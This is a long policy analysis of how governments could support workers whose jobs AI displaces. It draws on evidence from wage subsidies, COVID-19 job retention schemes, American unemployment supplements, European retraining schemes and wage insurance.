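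Borland and Hunt (2023), in *JobKeeper*, recommend that Australia consider a short-time work scheme. The evaluation for the Treasury disagrees, because Australia has no unemployment insurance system to run it alongside and firms can lay people off cheaply. It also argues that wage subsidies help firms restart sooner, since they pay for hours worked as well as hours lost. That advantage disappears if the work does not return.

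### Firms that automate and still grow

A bank that hands its customer support to an AI system keeps its revenue and lowers its costs, so it would fail the turnover test for wage subsidies in Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and New Zealand, although it may be about to dismiss hundreds of people. Firms that are losing business would pass, such as a translation agency whose clients now use software. As with freelancers, a comparison with the previous year would stop showing a loss once the agency's sales had settled at the lower level. If the comparison is with a fixed year before the shock, the agency qualifies indefinitely, and the state keeps subsidising wages in a trade that has lost its customers.

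An eligibility test based on jobs instead of sales would cover the bank, but only after it had cut staff, or if officials believed its threat to do so. The evaluation for the Australian Treasury recommends a JobKeeper-type subsidy only for temporary shocks from outside the economy that affect the whole country. That would exclude a lasting loss of jobs in a few professions.

A government could drop the test and subsidise labour permanently, to make people cheaper relative to software. How large the subsidy must be depends on the price of the software:

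s = W − p − v

To keep an employee from being replaced by software, a wage subsidy has to cover the difference between what the employee and the software cost the firm for the same work, minus any extra value the firm gets from having a person do it. Suppose a clerk costs €4,000 a month and software that does her work costs €400. If the firm gets no extra value from employing her, the subsidy has to be €3,600, or 90% of her cost. If customers' preference for dealing with her is worth €1,000 a month to the firm, €2,600 is enough. Abolishing the €700 of employer contributions would save the firm much less than either amount.

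Deadweight raises the cost further. Suppose the firm has ten such clerks and the software can replace six of them. The government doesn't know which six, so it pays €3,600 a month for each of the ten, or €36,000 in total, to save six jobs. That is €6,000 per job saved, 1.5 times what a clerk costs and almost four times an unemployment benefit of €1,600. The subsidy must also rise when the price of the software falls.

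The sums are quite different where software is only slightly cheaper than a worker. If software cost €3,600 a month to do the work of a €4,000 clerk, a subsidy of €400 for each of the ten would save the six jobs at about €670 each, well below the cost of an unemployment benefit. Society would also give up little by not automating, since the software saves only €400 a month per clerk. This is the strongest case for lower taxes on labour, and it may apply while AI still needs a lot of supervision. The case weakens as software gets cheaper, and a government that had promised a permanent subsidy would find it hard to withdraw.

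### Paying firms to hire

Retention subsidies do not help a graduate looking for her first job, and they can put her at a disadvantage. Australia's JobKeeper at first covered only people who had joined their firm by 1 March 2020, so a firm could get A$1,500 a fortnight for an existing employee and nothing for a new one. Workers who changed employer lost their eligibility. In August the government moved the cut-off date to 1 July.

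Between 2007 and 2009, Sweden cut employers' contributions for workers up to their mid-twenties in steps, from over 30% of pay to about half that. Saez and colleagues found that youth employment rose by two to three percentage points, with stronger effects in firms short of credit, according to the Government of Canada's *Report on Federal Tax Expenditures* (2022). The report also mentions a positive effect in Hungary, a German study in which subsidised small jobs crowded out ordinary ones, and older research that found little effect.

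Even the Swedish tax cut would be expensive for each job it created if most young people would have worked anyway. If 60 in every 100 would have had jobs without the tax cut and another 2.5 found work because of it, 96% of the subsidised jobs would have existed regardless. A tax cut worth 16% of pay on all 62.5 jobs would cost the equivalent of 10 full-year salaries, or four times a year's pay for each new job.

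Subsidising only new hires avoids spending on people already in work. In 2009 France exempted very small firms from employer contributions on new low-paid hires. Cahuc, Carcillo and Le Barbanchon (2019), in *The Effectiveness of Hiring Credits*, found that employment rose and wages did not, but they attribute the success partly to the measure being unexpected and temporary. Their simulations suggest that a permanent credit would cost much more per job, because wages would have time to adjust. That higher cost is a problem for a scheme meant to offset a lasting fall in hiring.

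A wage subsidy can be a permanent programme that supports each worker for a limited time, which makes it useful for trainees. Junior staff often do routine work while they learn harder work, and firms lose part of what they invest in training when trained staff leave. Suppose a trainee costs €3,000 a month and software could do her present tasks for €300. Over two years, the firm pays €64,800 more for her than for the software. Once trained, she is worth €1,500 a month more than she costs, or €72,000 over four years. If there is an even chance that she leaves as soon as she is trained, the firm can expect only €36,000 back, so it buys the software. A subsidy of €1,200 a month for the two years, 40% of her cost, would cover the €28,800 shortfall.

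The required rate is less than half the 90% needed for the clerk, because this trainee will later do work that the software cannot. That assumption has some support, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment grew among workers in their late thirties and forties in the same occupations where it fell among young people. If AI takes over the senior work too, the subsidy will have paid for training that nobody needs.

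Displaced workers who change occupation can also be worth less to an employer than their wage at first. A former translator hired as a customer adviser on €3,000 a month might be worth only €2,000 to her employer for the first six months. A one-off subsidy of €6,000 would cover the difference and cost less than four months of unemployment benefit at €1,600 a month. Card, Kluve and Weber (2018), who combined more than 200 evaluations of programmes for jobseekers, found larger gains for the long-term unemployed, which supports subsidies of this kind. But most such studies track only the participants, and a subsidised recruit may have taken a job that someone else would have got. Paying only when a firm's total headcount grows would limit this, though it would exclude shrinking firms that still wanted to train a few young people.

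A hiring subsidy is easier to make automatic than a retention subsidy. The tax office could pay it whenever a firm's payroll return showed a recruit who was in their first job or had been claiming unemployment benefit, without asking about turnover or AI. But the scheme would spend nothing on an unemployed graduate until a firm hired her, so its spending could be lowest when the fewest firms were recruiting.

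## What COVID-19 showed about whole systems

Besides subsidising wages, most governments in 2020 widened short-time work or raised unemployment benefits, while income tax and social contributions fell automatically as people earned less. Household incomes depended on all of these together. The pandemic is the one recent case in which whole national systems faced a sudden loss of work concentrated in certain sectors.

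### Keeping jobs or paying the unemployed

In April 2020, 15% of salaried workers in Germany, 31% in Italy and 35% in France were on short-time work, according to Giupponi and Landais. The United States relied on unemployment insurance instead. Giupponi and colleagues report that the share of working-age Americans drawing unemployment benefits rose from about 2% to 12%, while short-time work there barely grew.

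The OECD's *Job retention schemes during the COVID-19 crisis* (2021) estimates that short-time work and wage subsidies supported about 60 million jobs at the peak, roughly 20% of employment in member countries and more than ten times the number in the 2008–2009 recession. In New Zealand the share reached 66%. The average across member countries had dropped to 7% by September 2020. Use followed the lockdowns closely. In seven European countries, the schemes supported more than half of all jobs in hotels and restaurants in spring 2020, against 19% across the private sector. Finance, where people could work from home, used them little.

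Britain had no short-time work scheme before March 2020. Its furlough scheme, which ran until September 2021, paid 80% of wages for hours not worked, up to £2,500 a month, for people on a payroll on 19 March. Employers at first paid nothing for those hours. At its peak, the scheme covered 21% of the working-age population, according to the IMF working paper *How Effective were Job-Retention Schemes during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Lam and Solovyeva, 2023). The government also raised Universal Credit by £20 a week from April 2020 to October 2021, giving a single person over 25 about £410 a month plus help with rent. It did not raise contributory jobseeker's allowance.

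British employees' incomes therefore depended heavily on whether their employer furloughed or dismissed them. Someone earning £2,500 a month got £2,000 on furlough. If she was dismissed instead, she got about £320 in jobseeker's allowance, and savings above £16,000 or a partner's salary could rule out Universal Credit.

### How much the systems absorbed

Christl, De Poli and colleagues (2021), a team of European Commission researchers and academics, used EUROMOD to estimate the combined effect in *The cushioning effect of fiscal policy in the EU during the COVID-19*. They took household survey data on 2017 incomes, adjusted the amounts to 2020 and applied the 2020 tax and benefit rules. They used labour market statistics to find how many workers in each group, by sex or sector for example, had become unemployed or moved onto a compensation scheme, and randomly assigned workers in the survey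 to these outcomes until the numbers matched. They then compared the result with the same households in a year without a pandemic.

In the simulation, market income in the EU fell by 5.1% and disposable income by 1.3%, with taxes and benefits absorbing 73.3% of the loss. Special compensation schemes (short-time work and payments to the self-employed) contributed 35.2 percentage points of this. Lower taxes and contributions added about 28 points, and unemployment benefits supplied most of the remaining 10.

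The share absorbed ran from 46% in the Netherlands to 93% in Denmark. The Dutch figure is misleading because the simulation does not count the government's subsidy to employers who kept paying full wages, as those workers' market income never fell. *Monetary compensation schemes during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Christl, De Poli and colleagues, 2022), a revised version with newer survey data, includes the subsidy. In it, Malta has the lowest share, at 47.6%, and Denmark still has the highest, at 95.2%, of which compensation schemes account for 84 points. The EU total hardly changes, at 74.4%.

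Lam and Solovyeva used a similar method for 26 EU countries, leaving out Germany, and found that taxes and benefits absorbed 78% of the loss on average. Job retention schemes contributed 47 percentage points and unemployment benefits 9. The share absorbed was about 55% in Malta and Poland and almost 100% in Belgium and Denmark. Lam and Solovyeva's average is higher than Christl and colleagues' figure partly because they averaged national results, whereas Christl and colleagues added up incomes across the EU, which gives large countries more weight.

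Lam and Solovyeva describe the 78% as almost double the 37% that the 2019 systems would have absorbed. But the 37% is for a 5% fall in everyone's market income, not for job losses. They report that a version with more unemployment gave a similar total, but in simulations by Dolls and colleagues and by Bornukova and Riera Mallol, the share absorbed was 44% to 47% when people lost their jobs. Compared with that range, the 2020 measures added about 30 percentage points instead of 40.

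Simulations can also overstate what the compensation schemes added. When Christl and colleagues removed the schemes from the 2022 simulation, the share absorbed fell by more than 40 percentage points in Denmark, the Netherlands, Croatia and Romania. That version assumes that workers on reduced hours would have kept their contracts and gone without the lost pay. In practice, employers would have dismissed many of them, and those people would have claimed unemployment insurance. Christl and colleagues call the assumption extreme and treat the result as an upper bound.

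In the 2021 simulation, the poorest fifth of households lost 6.2% of their market income but only 0.2% of their disposable income, while the richest fifth lost 4.7% and 1.9%. In a few countries the poorest fifth got back more than they had lost, usually because compensation schemes paid a flat amount. These schemes mattered less at higher incomes, where payments were capped and lower taxes offset more of the loss.

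### The American supplements

In March 2020, the US Congress added $600 a week to every unemployment benefit from April to July. Ganong, Noel and Vavra (2020), in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic*, explain that the amount was flat partly because officials thought it wasn't feasible to vary it with each person's earnings. Congress chose $600 to bring the average state benefit up to the average wage. But most people earn less than the average, and those who lost their jobs in the pandemic had earned less than unemployed people usually have, so 76% of workers eligible for regular unemployment insurance could get more than their old pay. The median replacement rate was 145% before tax.

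Nevada, a state with average benefits, paid 52% of previous earnings up to $469 a week in 2020. The table applies that formula with and without the supplement, and also with the $300 a week that Congress approved for 2021. People out of work in the spring and summer of 2020 had earned a median of $630 a week and a mean of $886. The highest salary in the table is the analyst's from the earlier examples.

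| Previous weekly pay | Regular benefit | With $300 | With $600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $630 | $328 (52%) | $628 (100%) | $928 (147%) |
| $886 | $461 (52%) | $761 (86%) | $1,061 (120%) |
| $1,500 | $469 (31%) | $769 (51%) | $1,069 (71%) |
| $2,885 | $469 (16%) | $769 (27%) | $1,069 (37%) |

Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, followed the bank accounts of JPMorgan Chase customers. State offices could not process all the claims at once, so some people who lost their jobs at the end of March got their first payment in early April and others only at the end of May. Both groups had lost their jobs, so comparing them showed the effect of the payments. Households spent 42 cents of each extra dollar within a month. Estimates based on later changes in the supplements were lower, down to 27 cents. Unemployed households normally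 cut their spending, but while the $600 weekly supplement lasted they spent more than before the pandemic and still added to their savings.

The supplements had a small effect on job search. A 10% higher benefit lengthened unemployment by 0.6% to 1.1% under the $600 supplement and by 1.0% to 2.2% under the $300 supplement. Ganong and colleagues calculate that the supplements explain more than 20% of the recovery in total spending, but only 5% of the shortfall in employment. An earlier version of the study, *Spending and Job Search Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits* (Ganong, Greig and colleagues, 2021), estimated that the expanded benefits raised overall spending by 2.0% to 2.6% and lowered employment by 0.2% to 0.4%.

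Whether $600 was the right amount depends on its purpose. The Baily–Chetty formula weighs the fall in spending after a job loss against the effect on job search. Spending rose, so the supplement was too high for most recipients if judged as insurance alone. The argument for it is that it supported demand. In a 2022 review, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth judged expanded unemployment insurance about as effective at raising consumption as the payments Congress sent to most households. Ganong and colleagues rate it as more effective. They estimate that a government trying to raise spending should give each unemployed household up to $2,000 before sending any money to everyone, which agrees with the ranking in the model by Grancini and colleagues.

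### Political decisions and payroll records

Much of the cushioning in 2020 was discretionary, even in countries with standing schemes. Germany lowered the share of staff that had to lose pay for a firm to qualify from a third to 10%, and raised the allowance for people who stayed on short-time work for longer. Italy admitted firms of any size and stopped asking for proof of economic need. The simulations apply the new and old rules together, so they don't separate out what the old rules alone would have paid. The 35 points from compensation schemes are therefore partly automatic in Germany, France and Italy, and wholly discretionary in countries such as Greece that had no scheme before the pandemic.

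The drawback of depending on new decisions was clearest in the United States. In late July 2020, Democrats in Congress wanted to keep the $600 unemployment supplement, while some Republicans proposed $400. They could not agree, so the supplement fell to zero, and unemployed households immediately cut their spending. An executive order provided a few weeks of smaller payments, most of which arrived late, and the $300 supplement did not start until January 2021. Unemployment stayed above normal throughout those five months.

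Countries that already had payment systems in place generally paid faster, but a standing scheme was only one part of those systems. New Zealand's wage subsidy was new, yet the government paid it within two working days of approving a claim, according to the OECD. Australia, Estonia and Latvia also paid out under new schemes within days of an application. In most other countries the money came on a fixed day of the following month, and in a few it took two months or more.

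The countries that paid quickly had a way to reach firms and a sum that was easy to work out. New Zealand paid two flat rates. Britain could base payments on individual wages, which was harder, because employers were already reporting each person's pay to the tax authority. The government announced the furlough scheme on 20 March, and a month later employers could claim 80% of each worker's wage. American state offices also had earnings records, but their systems could not easily apply a new percentage to them, so Congress settled on the same amount for a cleaner and an analyst. Existing records and software thus affected both how quickly the money arrived and how well it matched lost wages.

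Standing schemes also have the advantage that firms already know them. In the 2008–2009 recession, countries that introduced short-time work for the first time had trouble getting firms to use it. In 2020, firms used new schemes as widely as old ones, helped by generous terms and by lockdowns that made it clear they qualified. It would be less clear to an employer gradually losing customers to AI that it qualified.

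### When the jobs do not come back

In 2020, governments were supporting people through a disruption that everyone expected to be temporary. Restaurants reopened and many American employers recalled the people they had laid off. Even so, the number of people in OECD countries who had been unemployed for at least six months was 60% higher at the end of 2020, according to the OECD (2021). If AI had taken the jobs, there would be no reopening date, and most employers would have no reason to keep people on contract. Without the compensation schemes, displaced workers would claim unemployment insurance, and the share absorbed in the first year would probably be nearer the 44% to 47% of the earlier simulations than the 73% of 2020. It would then fall as insurance ran out. Few people ran out of insurance during the pandemic because Congress and several European governments extended benefits. In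 California, fewer than 3 in 1,000 recipients exhausted theirs between April 2020 and February 2021.

The estimates for household demand depend on the same expectation. Christl and colleagues (2022) assume that only households unable to meet an unexpected expense cut their spending when income falls, and on that basis they find that taxes and benefits prevented almost all of the potential fall in demand in Austria, Denmark and France. The assumption is reasonable for a few months on reduced pay, but not for a permanent loss of income.

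The American supplements had only a small effect on job search, and this finding would partly apply to job losses from AI. Ganong and colleagues attribute about half of the difference from earlier, larger estimates to the supplements being temporary and to low hiring, and they expect both factors to apply in other recessions. Recalls and other features of the pandemic explain the rest. Hiring would also be low in an occupation where AI had eliminated many jobs, so a supplement for some months would probably do little harm there. The experience of 2020 provides no evidence on a supplement lasting for years. The Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment* cites research by Coombs and colleagues on the early withdrawal of benefits in 2021. They found that losing the whole benefit made people more likely to return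 to work, while losing only the $300 supplement did not.

The finding on spending seems more durable. Households changed their spending in the week their benefits changed, even though the law had set the end date of the $600 supplement months earlier. People who had little in the bank years before the pandemic kept spending a large share of each extra dollar even after the supplements had raised their balances. If displaced clerks behave the same way, they would cut their spending in local shops almost as soon as their insurance ended. Professionals with larger savings might react more slowly, but Ganong and colleagues studied few of them.

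Hours worked in low-paying occupations fell by over 28% across the OECD in 2020, 18 points more than in high-paying ones, according to Austaxpolicy's *OECD Releases Employment Outlook 2021* (2021). Flat payments and capped allowances suited these losses because a modest sum replaced most or all of a waiter's wage. The pandemic hardly tested such support on the people most exposed to AI. In Switzerland, for example, highly educated employees were the least likely to be on short-time work, because many could do their jobs from home.

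Replacing 60% of the Nevada analyst's pay would have taken a supplement of about $1,260 a week, more than twice the $600 Congress approved. The $600 would have given almost nobody in her profession more than their salary, and would have left most with well under half of it. The high shares absorbed in 2020 therefore partly reflect who lost work. Under the same rules, a wave of laid-off analysts and programmers would have had lower replacement rates, though the income tax they no longer owed would have kept the coefficient up.

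Governments also accepted very large deficits. The US federal deficit was about 15% of GDP in the 2020 fiscal year, Britain's was similar in 2020–21, and the EU countries' combined deficit was about 7%. Lam and Solovyeva report that job retention schemes cost the richer EU countries about 2% of GDP, roughly a third of their pandemic support. The EU suspended its budget rules and offered member states up to €100 billion in loans for short-time work and similar schemes. Interest rates were close to zero, and governments could present the borrowing as a response to a one-off emergency.

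A lasting loss of jobs would cost governments money every year, and could lead to the kind of tax rises and benefit cuts that Dolls and colleagues studied in the euro area after 2008. But AI that replaces office staff would probably raise output, which collapsed in 2020, so there could be more income to tax. Whether governments collected more tax would depend on how heavily they taxed profits compared with wages.

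The political conditions of 2020 may be the hardest to repeat. Governments had closed the businesses themselves, so the cause of the job losses was clear and few people argued that workers should bear the loss. Parliaments passed measures in two weeks that would normally take years. With AI, economists still disagree about how many jobs it has eliminated. A government that waits for them to agree could leave displaced workers on the ordinary benefit rules for a long time.

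## Income support tied to retraining or a new job

Most of the benefits described so far end when a worker starts another job, even if it pays much less than the old one. Someone whose occupation has shrunk can lose more income from that pay cut than from the months without work.

### Lower pay for years

*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) compared long-serving employees who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in seven European countries with similar employees who were not laid off. Five years later, displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden were earning roughly 10% less than they otherwise would have. The loss was about three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, with France and Austria in between.

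Southern Europeans lost more mainly because they were less likely to find another job. Among people who did find one, pay fell in every country, partly because some firms pay more than others for the same work, and workers who leave those firms lose the premium. A benefit that tops up low pay would therefore miss much of the loss in Spain, where the larger problem is getting hired.

People also lose more when they are laid off in a weak labour market. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, added up 20 years of lost earnings for American men with several years' service, giving later years less weight. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs while national unemployment was below 6% lost 1.4 years of their old earnings. When unemployment was above 8%, they lost 2.8 years. Half pay for 26 weeks replaces a quarter of a year's earnings, which is less than a fifth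 of the smaller loss and less than a tenth of the larger one.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after a job loss to technological change, which they measured by how far the skills requested in job advertisements had changed in each occupation. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paid occupations that still used their old ones. A displaced translator could have to do the same, although the data come from before generative AI, when an occupation was more likely to change than to disappear.

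### Schemes built for lasting change

Several governments have schemes for workers whose jobs are not coming back.

| Scheme | Who starts it | What the worker gets | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifizierungsgeld, Germany | The employer, normally with a works or collective agreement | 60% of net pay lost during training, 67% with children | About 350 people, April 2024 to December 2025 |
| Transfer companies, Germany | An employer cutting jobs, usually with its works council | The same rates for up to 12 months, with advice and short courses | 478 transfer measures begun in 2025, about 39,000 planned participants |
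| RED mechanism, Spain | The national government, for a whole sector | 70% of earnings up to a ceiling, for up to two years | Rare; first used for travel agencies in 2022 |
| Job security councils, Sweden | The redundant worker, under a collective agreement | Advice, help with job search, training and some payments | Agreements cover about 90% of the labour market |
| Labour foundations, Austria | Firms, industry bodies or federal states | Unemployment benefit for three to four years of training | About 11,200 people in 2023 |
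| Trade Adjustment Assistance, United States | Workers, their union or their employer, by petition | Extended benefits during training | About 280,000 workers certified in 2010; closed to new cases since 2022 |
| European Globalisation Adjustment Fund | A national government, after at least 200 job losses | Training, advice and allowances | About 170,000 workers since 2007 |

Germany's Qualifizierungsgeld, a training allowance, suits a firm like the insurer with 40 clerks and new claims software, which wants to keep its staff but needs them to do other work. The employer pays for the course, which must last more than 120 hours, and the federal employment agency replaces part of the pay that staff lose while attending. At least 20% of the workforce must need retraining because of structural change, or 10% in firms with fewer than 250 employees. Firms with fewer than ten employees can use a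 written declaration instead of the works agreement that is normally required. The German government considers 350 users too few to judge whether the allowance saves jobs, but such low take-up suggests that firms find the conditions too demanding or would rather recruit people who already have the skills.

German transfer companies take on workers whose employer is about to dismiss them. The workers give up their old contract and sign one with the transfer company for up to a year, and the old employer pays part of the cost. The government's count of 39,000 covers transfer measures, a legal term for the advice and skills assessments that workers often receive before joining, so fewer people may have entered a transfer company. Small firms can in theory set one up, but most have too few workers or too little money.

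There is little evidence on transfer companies. *Brücken in die Zukunft*, a study by Eichhorst and Rinne (2025) for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, reviews it. A 2007 evaluation found that participants were no more likely to find work than users of the ordinary employment service. Fackler and colleagues (2023) compared similar firms that did and did not set up a transfer company when they cut jobs. Joining one raised the chance of having a job five years later by about five percentage points and had no clear effect on pay. Better-qualified workers from smaller layoffs seemed to benefit most, which is mildly encouraging for office staff. Eichhorst and Rinne suspect that pay did not rise because the courses are short, and point out that the firms running transfer companies can lose money by finding people jobs quickly.

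The sectoral version of Spain's RED mechanism covers sectors where lasting change forces workers to retrain or move to another occupation. The council of ministers has to activate it, and unions and employers' organisations can request this. Firms in the sector then apply individually with a training plan. Staff receive 70% of their earnings, up to roughly €1,500 a month, without using up their unemployment insurance. The travel agencies that were first to use it employed only a few thousand people in total. Activating support by sector also suits job losses from AI poorly, because accountants and secretaries work in every sector.

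Sweden's job security councils need no such decision. Unions and employers' associations run them under collective agreements, and employers fund them with a small percentage of their wage bill. White-collar staff initiated the first agreement in the 1970s because they thought the public employment service did too little for people affected by changes such as new technology. The council for private-sector white-collar staff now covers about 1.1 million employees in 30,000 firms, whether or not they belong to a union. A worker whose employer has signed the agreement can get help even if she is the only one losing her job. Eichhorst and Rinne judge the councils highly effective, mainly for people who already have qualifications and an established career. Temporary staff have only recently gained access to some of the services.

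*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions in the United States likewise run unemployment benefits and retraining. They would start from a much weaker base, since few American workers belong to unions.

Swedes in mid-career can also apply for study support before losing their jobs. Since 2022, people who have worked for at least eight of the past 14 years have been able to study full time for up to 44 weeks on as much as 80% of their pay. The grant is capped at a little over SEK 20,000 a month, so an analyst might get less than half her salary, although she can take out a loan. The student finance agency could not keep up with the first applications, and some people got a decision only after their course had begun.

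Austria's labour foundations offer the longest training. Outplacement foundations serve people whose employers are cutting jobs. If the employer is insolvent, a federal state can set one up instead, and several small firms can share one. Implacement foundations train jobseekers for firms that cannot fill their vacancies, and had almost 80% of participants in 2023. People in either type can draw unemployment benefit for 156 weeks, or 209 if they are over 50 or on a longer course, and can study for anything from an apprenticeship certificate to a university degree. The public employment service spent about €23,700 per participant in 2023, not counting what firms and federal states paid.

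The first foundation opened in 1987, when the state-owned steel industry was shedding jobs. Winter-Ebmer (2001) compared its participants with similar workers over five years and found that the participants earned more and were more likely to have a job. The long-term gains exceeded the cost, even counting only the public budget. But only a minority of eligible workers took part, possibly because the foundation asked them to commit to full-time retraining. Participants lost income immediately and saw the benefits years later.

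The results for implacement foundations depend on what participants would otherwise have done. Eppel and colleagues (2022), as summarised by Eichhorst and Rinne, found that participants were 18.5 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidised job after six years than eligible people who did not join in the same month, and spent 19.8% more days in work over the six years. Compared with eligible people who started a job that month, participants were 7.4 points more likely to have an unsubsidised job after six years but spent 17.3% fewer days in work over the period. Someone who could get a job straight away would therefore probably work fewer days over six years if they chose long retraining instead. It makes more sense for people in an occupation that has stopped hiring.

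The European Globalisation Adjustment Fund pays 60% to 85% of the cost of helping workers after large layoffs, and the national government pays the rest. It can finance training, advice and grants to start a business, but it does not replace unemployment benefits. Its rules list automation among the possible causes of job loss. In 2024, the EU cut the fund's annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million in 2018 prices. At Austria's cost per participant, €30 million would pay for fewer than 1,300 people.

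Trade Adjustment Assistance was the largest of these schemes. Between 1975 and 1981, the US government certified 1.3 million workers as having lost their jobs because of imports, which entitled them to training and longer benefits. Service workers, who include most people in cognitive jobs, became eligible only in 2009, and Congress let the programme lapse in 2022. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Leibenluft 2026), a paper for Equitable Growth, reviews the programme's history for lessons about AI.

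### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a worker's old and new pay:

P = φ × (W₀ − W₁)

P is the payment, W₀ is the old pay, W₁ is the new pay and φ is the share of the difference between the old and new pay that the scheme covers. A worker who earns as much as before gets nothing. Most schemes also limit the total payment, its duration and the age of claimants.

The American version was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance. Workers aged 50 or over could skip the training and take a new job instead. If the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year, the government paid them half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a total of $10,000.

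Suppose a claims clerk of 52 earned $50,000 and finds a job at $38,000. She gets half the $12,000 difference, or $6,000, in the first year and $4,000 in the second, when she reaches the $10,000 limit. Her income before tax is $44,000, then $42,000, then $38,000 after the payments end. If the analyst on $150,000 took a job at $90,000, she would get nothing because her new salary would be above $50,000. Without the limits, she would get $30,000 a year, which many voters would find hard to accept for someone still earning $90,000.

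Hyman, Kovak and Leive evaluated the scheme by comparing displaced workers just above and just below the age limit of 50. Leibenluft reports that eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8% to 17% in the first two years, after which the effect faded. Over four years, eligible workers earned $18,000 more in total. The government recovered its costs because people claimed unemployment insurance for less time and paid more tax. The average payment was about $5,600, and only about 30,000 people took part between 2009 and 2021, according to Eichhorst and Rinne. Eligible workers returned to work sooner but were no more likely to change industry.

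Germany's scheme was less successful. From 2003 to 2011, unemployed people aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get half of the fall in their net pay, plus a top-up to their pension contributions. From 2007 the payments lasted two years, dropping to 30% of the fall in the second. Until 2009 fewer than 12,000 people a year used the scheme, and evaluations found no effect on eligible people's chances of finding work. The employment agency's data did not show who had received the payments, so researchers could only measure the effect on everyone eligible, most of whom never claimed. In an experiment, information leaflets raised take-up but helped only men aged 55 to 59 to find jobs.

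Since 2011, France has offered a form of wage insurance to people laid off for economic reasons. It lasts up to 12 months and pays at most half of a worker's remaining unemployment benefit, so it costs the insurance fund less than a long claim would. Participants seem to find work slightly faster and keep it longer.

The American evaluation is more convincing than the German ones because it compares people just either side of an age cutoff, who are otherwise alike. But it covers workers who lost jobs to trade and whose new jobs paid modest wages. Wage insurance helps only if employers are hiring. In the earlier example, where 5% of an occupation's jobseekers find work each month, raising that rate by 15%, to 5.75%, would cut the share still searching after a year from 54% to 49%. The payments end after two years, while the pay cut may last until retirement. If it did, a clerk of 62 who retired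 at 65 would have at most a third of her loss covered, and a clerk of 35 only a few per cent.

Employers might offer lower pay if they know the state will make up half the difference, in which case part of the money goes to them. Eichhorst and Rinne also mention that colleagues could resent a new recruit who ends up with more money for the same work. They advise against reviving the German scheme and would instead give a tax break to workers who take severance pay in monthly instalments while in a new job, which amounts to insurance paid for by the old employer. That could work for staff at large firms with generous severance terms, but it would do little for an assistant whose contract had ended without severance pay.

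In the United States, the economist Robert Litan's *Wage insurance* (2016) presented the idea as a policy that both parties could support. His *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026) set out a costed plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts.

The cost of wage insurance depends mostly on how many people find work and how much less they earn. Suppose AI displaced 2 million American workers in a year, 70% of them found new jobs, and 60% of those jobs paid less, by an average of $15,000 a year. Paying each of these 840,000 workers half the difference for two years would cost $12.6 billion, about a third of what states spend on ordinary unemployment insurance in a normal year. If the average pay cut were $30,000, the cost would double, but a total cap of $10,000 per person would limit it to $8.4 billion. Wage insurance is affordable even in a large shock, partly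 because people who find no job receive nothing.

### Does retraining work?

IAB (2026) evaluated vocational courses that unemployed people in Germany began in 2023 and 2024. It matched each participant with an unemployed person who had not started any programme in the following three months. Each pair shared an employment district, sex, age group and benefit status, and had become unemployed at about the same time.

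A year later, just under half of the comparison group had an unsubsidised job. Among people who had taken a course of up to three months, the share was about 15 percentage points higher. The gain was smaller for courses of three to six months, at 9 to 10 points, probably because participants had had less time to look for work. Every programme the IAB examined had its largest effects on people aged 55 and over.

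These are large gains, but someone who asks for a course may also be trying harder to find a job, and the matching cannot account for that. It also does not show whether a trained person took a vacancy that someone else would have filled. Most importantly, the participants were ordinary unemployed people in a weak but functioning labour market, where half the comparison group found work without a course. If thousands of administrators retrained for the same few openings, a smaller share of them would benefit.

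American studies of trade assistance disagree more. The research firm Mathematica (2012) found that after four years participants had almost caught up with similar unemployed workers in employment and earnings. But they had lost so much income while training that the net cost to society was $53,802 per participant. Only 37% of those who trained found work in the occupation they had trained for. Mathematica acknowledged that four years might be too short and that the Great Recession could have distorted the results.

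Hyman (2018) used 20 years of census data and a comparison less distorted by differences between workers who choose to train and those who don't. Some government investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry, so workers' access to the programme depended partly on who handled their case. Those who got in gave up about $10,000 in income while training and earned $50,000 more over ten years. The gains faded only in states where courses were short. Participants were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better job prospects. These results apply to cases on which investigators disagreed, and workers with clear-cut claims might have had different results.

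The Republican economic commentators Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed in the past and could leave millions of workers idle. The Mathematica study partly supports them, since much of the cost came from time out of work. Hyman's results and the Austrian ones point the other way over longer periods. The objection applies less to wage insurance, which pays only people who are working.

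The harder objection to retraining is that nobody knows which occupations will be safe. Even experts can be badly wrong, as Hinton was in his advice about radiologists, which The Argument cites against targeted programmes. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, says in its policy proposals that it cannot forecast AI capabilities with confidence even a few years ahead. A programmer who spends three years qualifying for another office job could find that AI can do that job too.

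The longer a course lasts, the greater the risk that AI takes over the occupation before the worker finishes training for it. If the chance of this is 10% a year, the occupation has a 97% chance of lasting through a three-month course and a 73% chance of lasting through a three-year degree. But Hyman found that longer training has more lasting effects, so short courses are not clearly better. A worker in her thirties might reasonably take the risk of a nursing degree, which Austria's foundations for care workers are designed to support, but a 58-year-old would have little time to recover the cost.

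Programmes can also rely on employers to forecast which workers they will need. Austrian implacement foundations train people for existing vacancies, although the firm does not have to hire them afterwards. Leibenluft recommends a similar American model, sectoral training, in which providers work with employers in a growing industry and combine courses with help finding a job. Research has found large and lasting gains for participants, but such programmes need industries that are hiring.

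Scale is also a problem. Gina Raimondo, the former US commerce secretary, is leading a $500 million retraining effort, but the neuroscientist Vivienne Ming doubts that any institution can keep up with AI (Fortune, 2026). From 2009 to 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance spent $9.2 billion on about 340,000 participants, or about $27,000 each. At that price, $500 million would cover about 18,500 people.

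### Who would have to prove that AI took their job?

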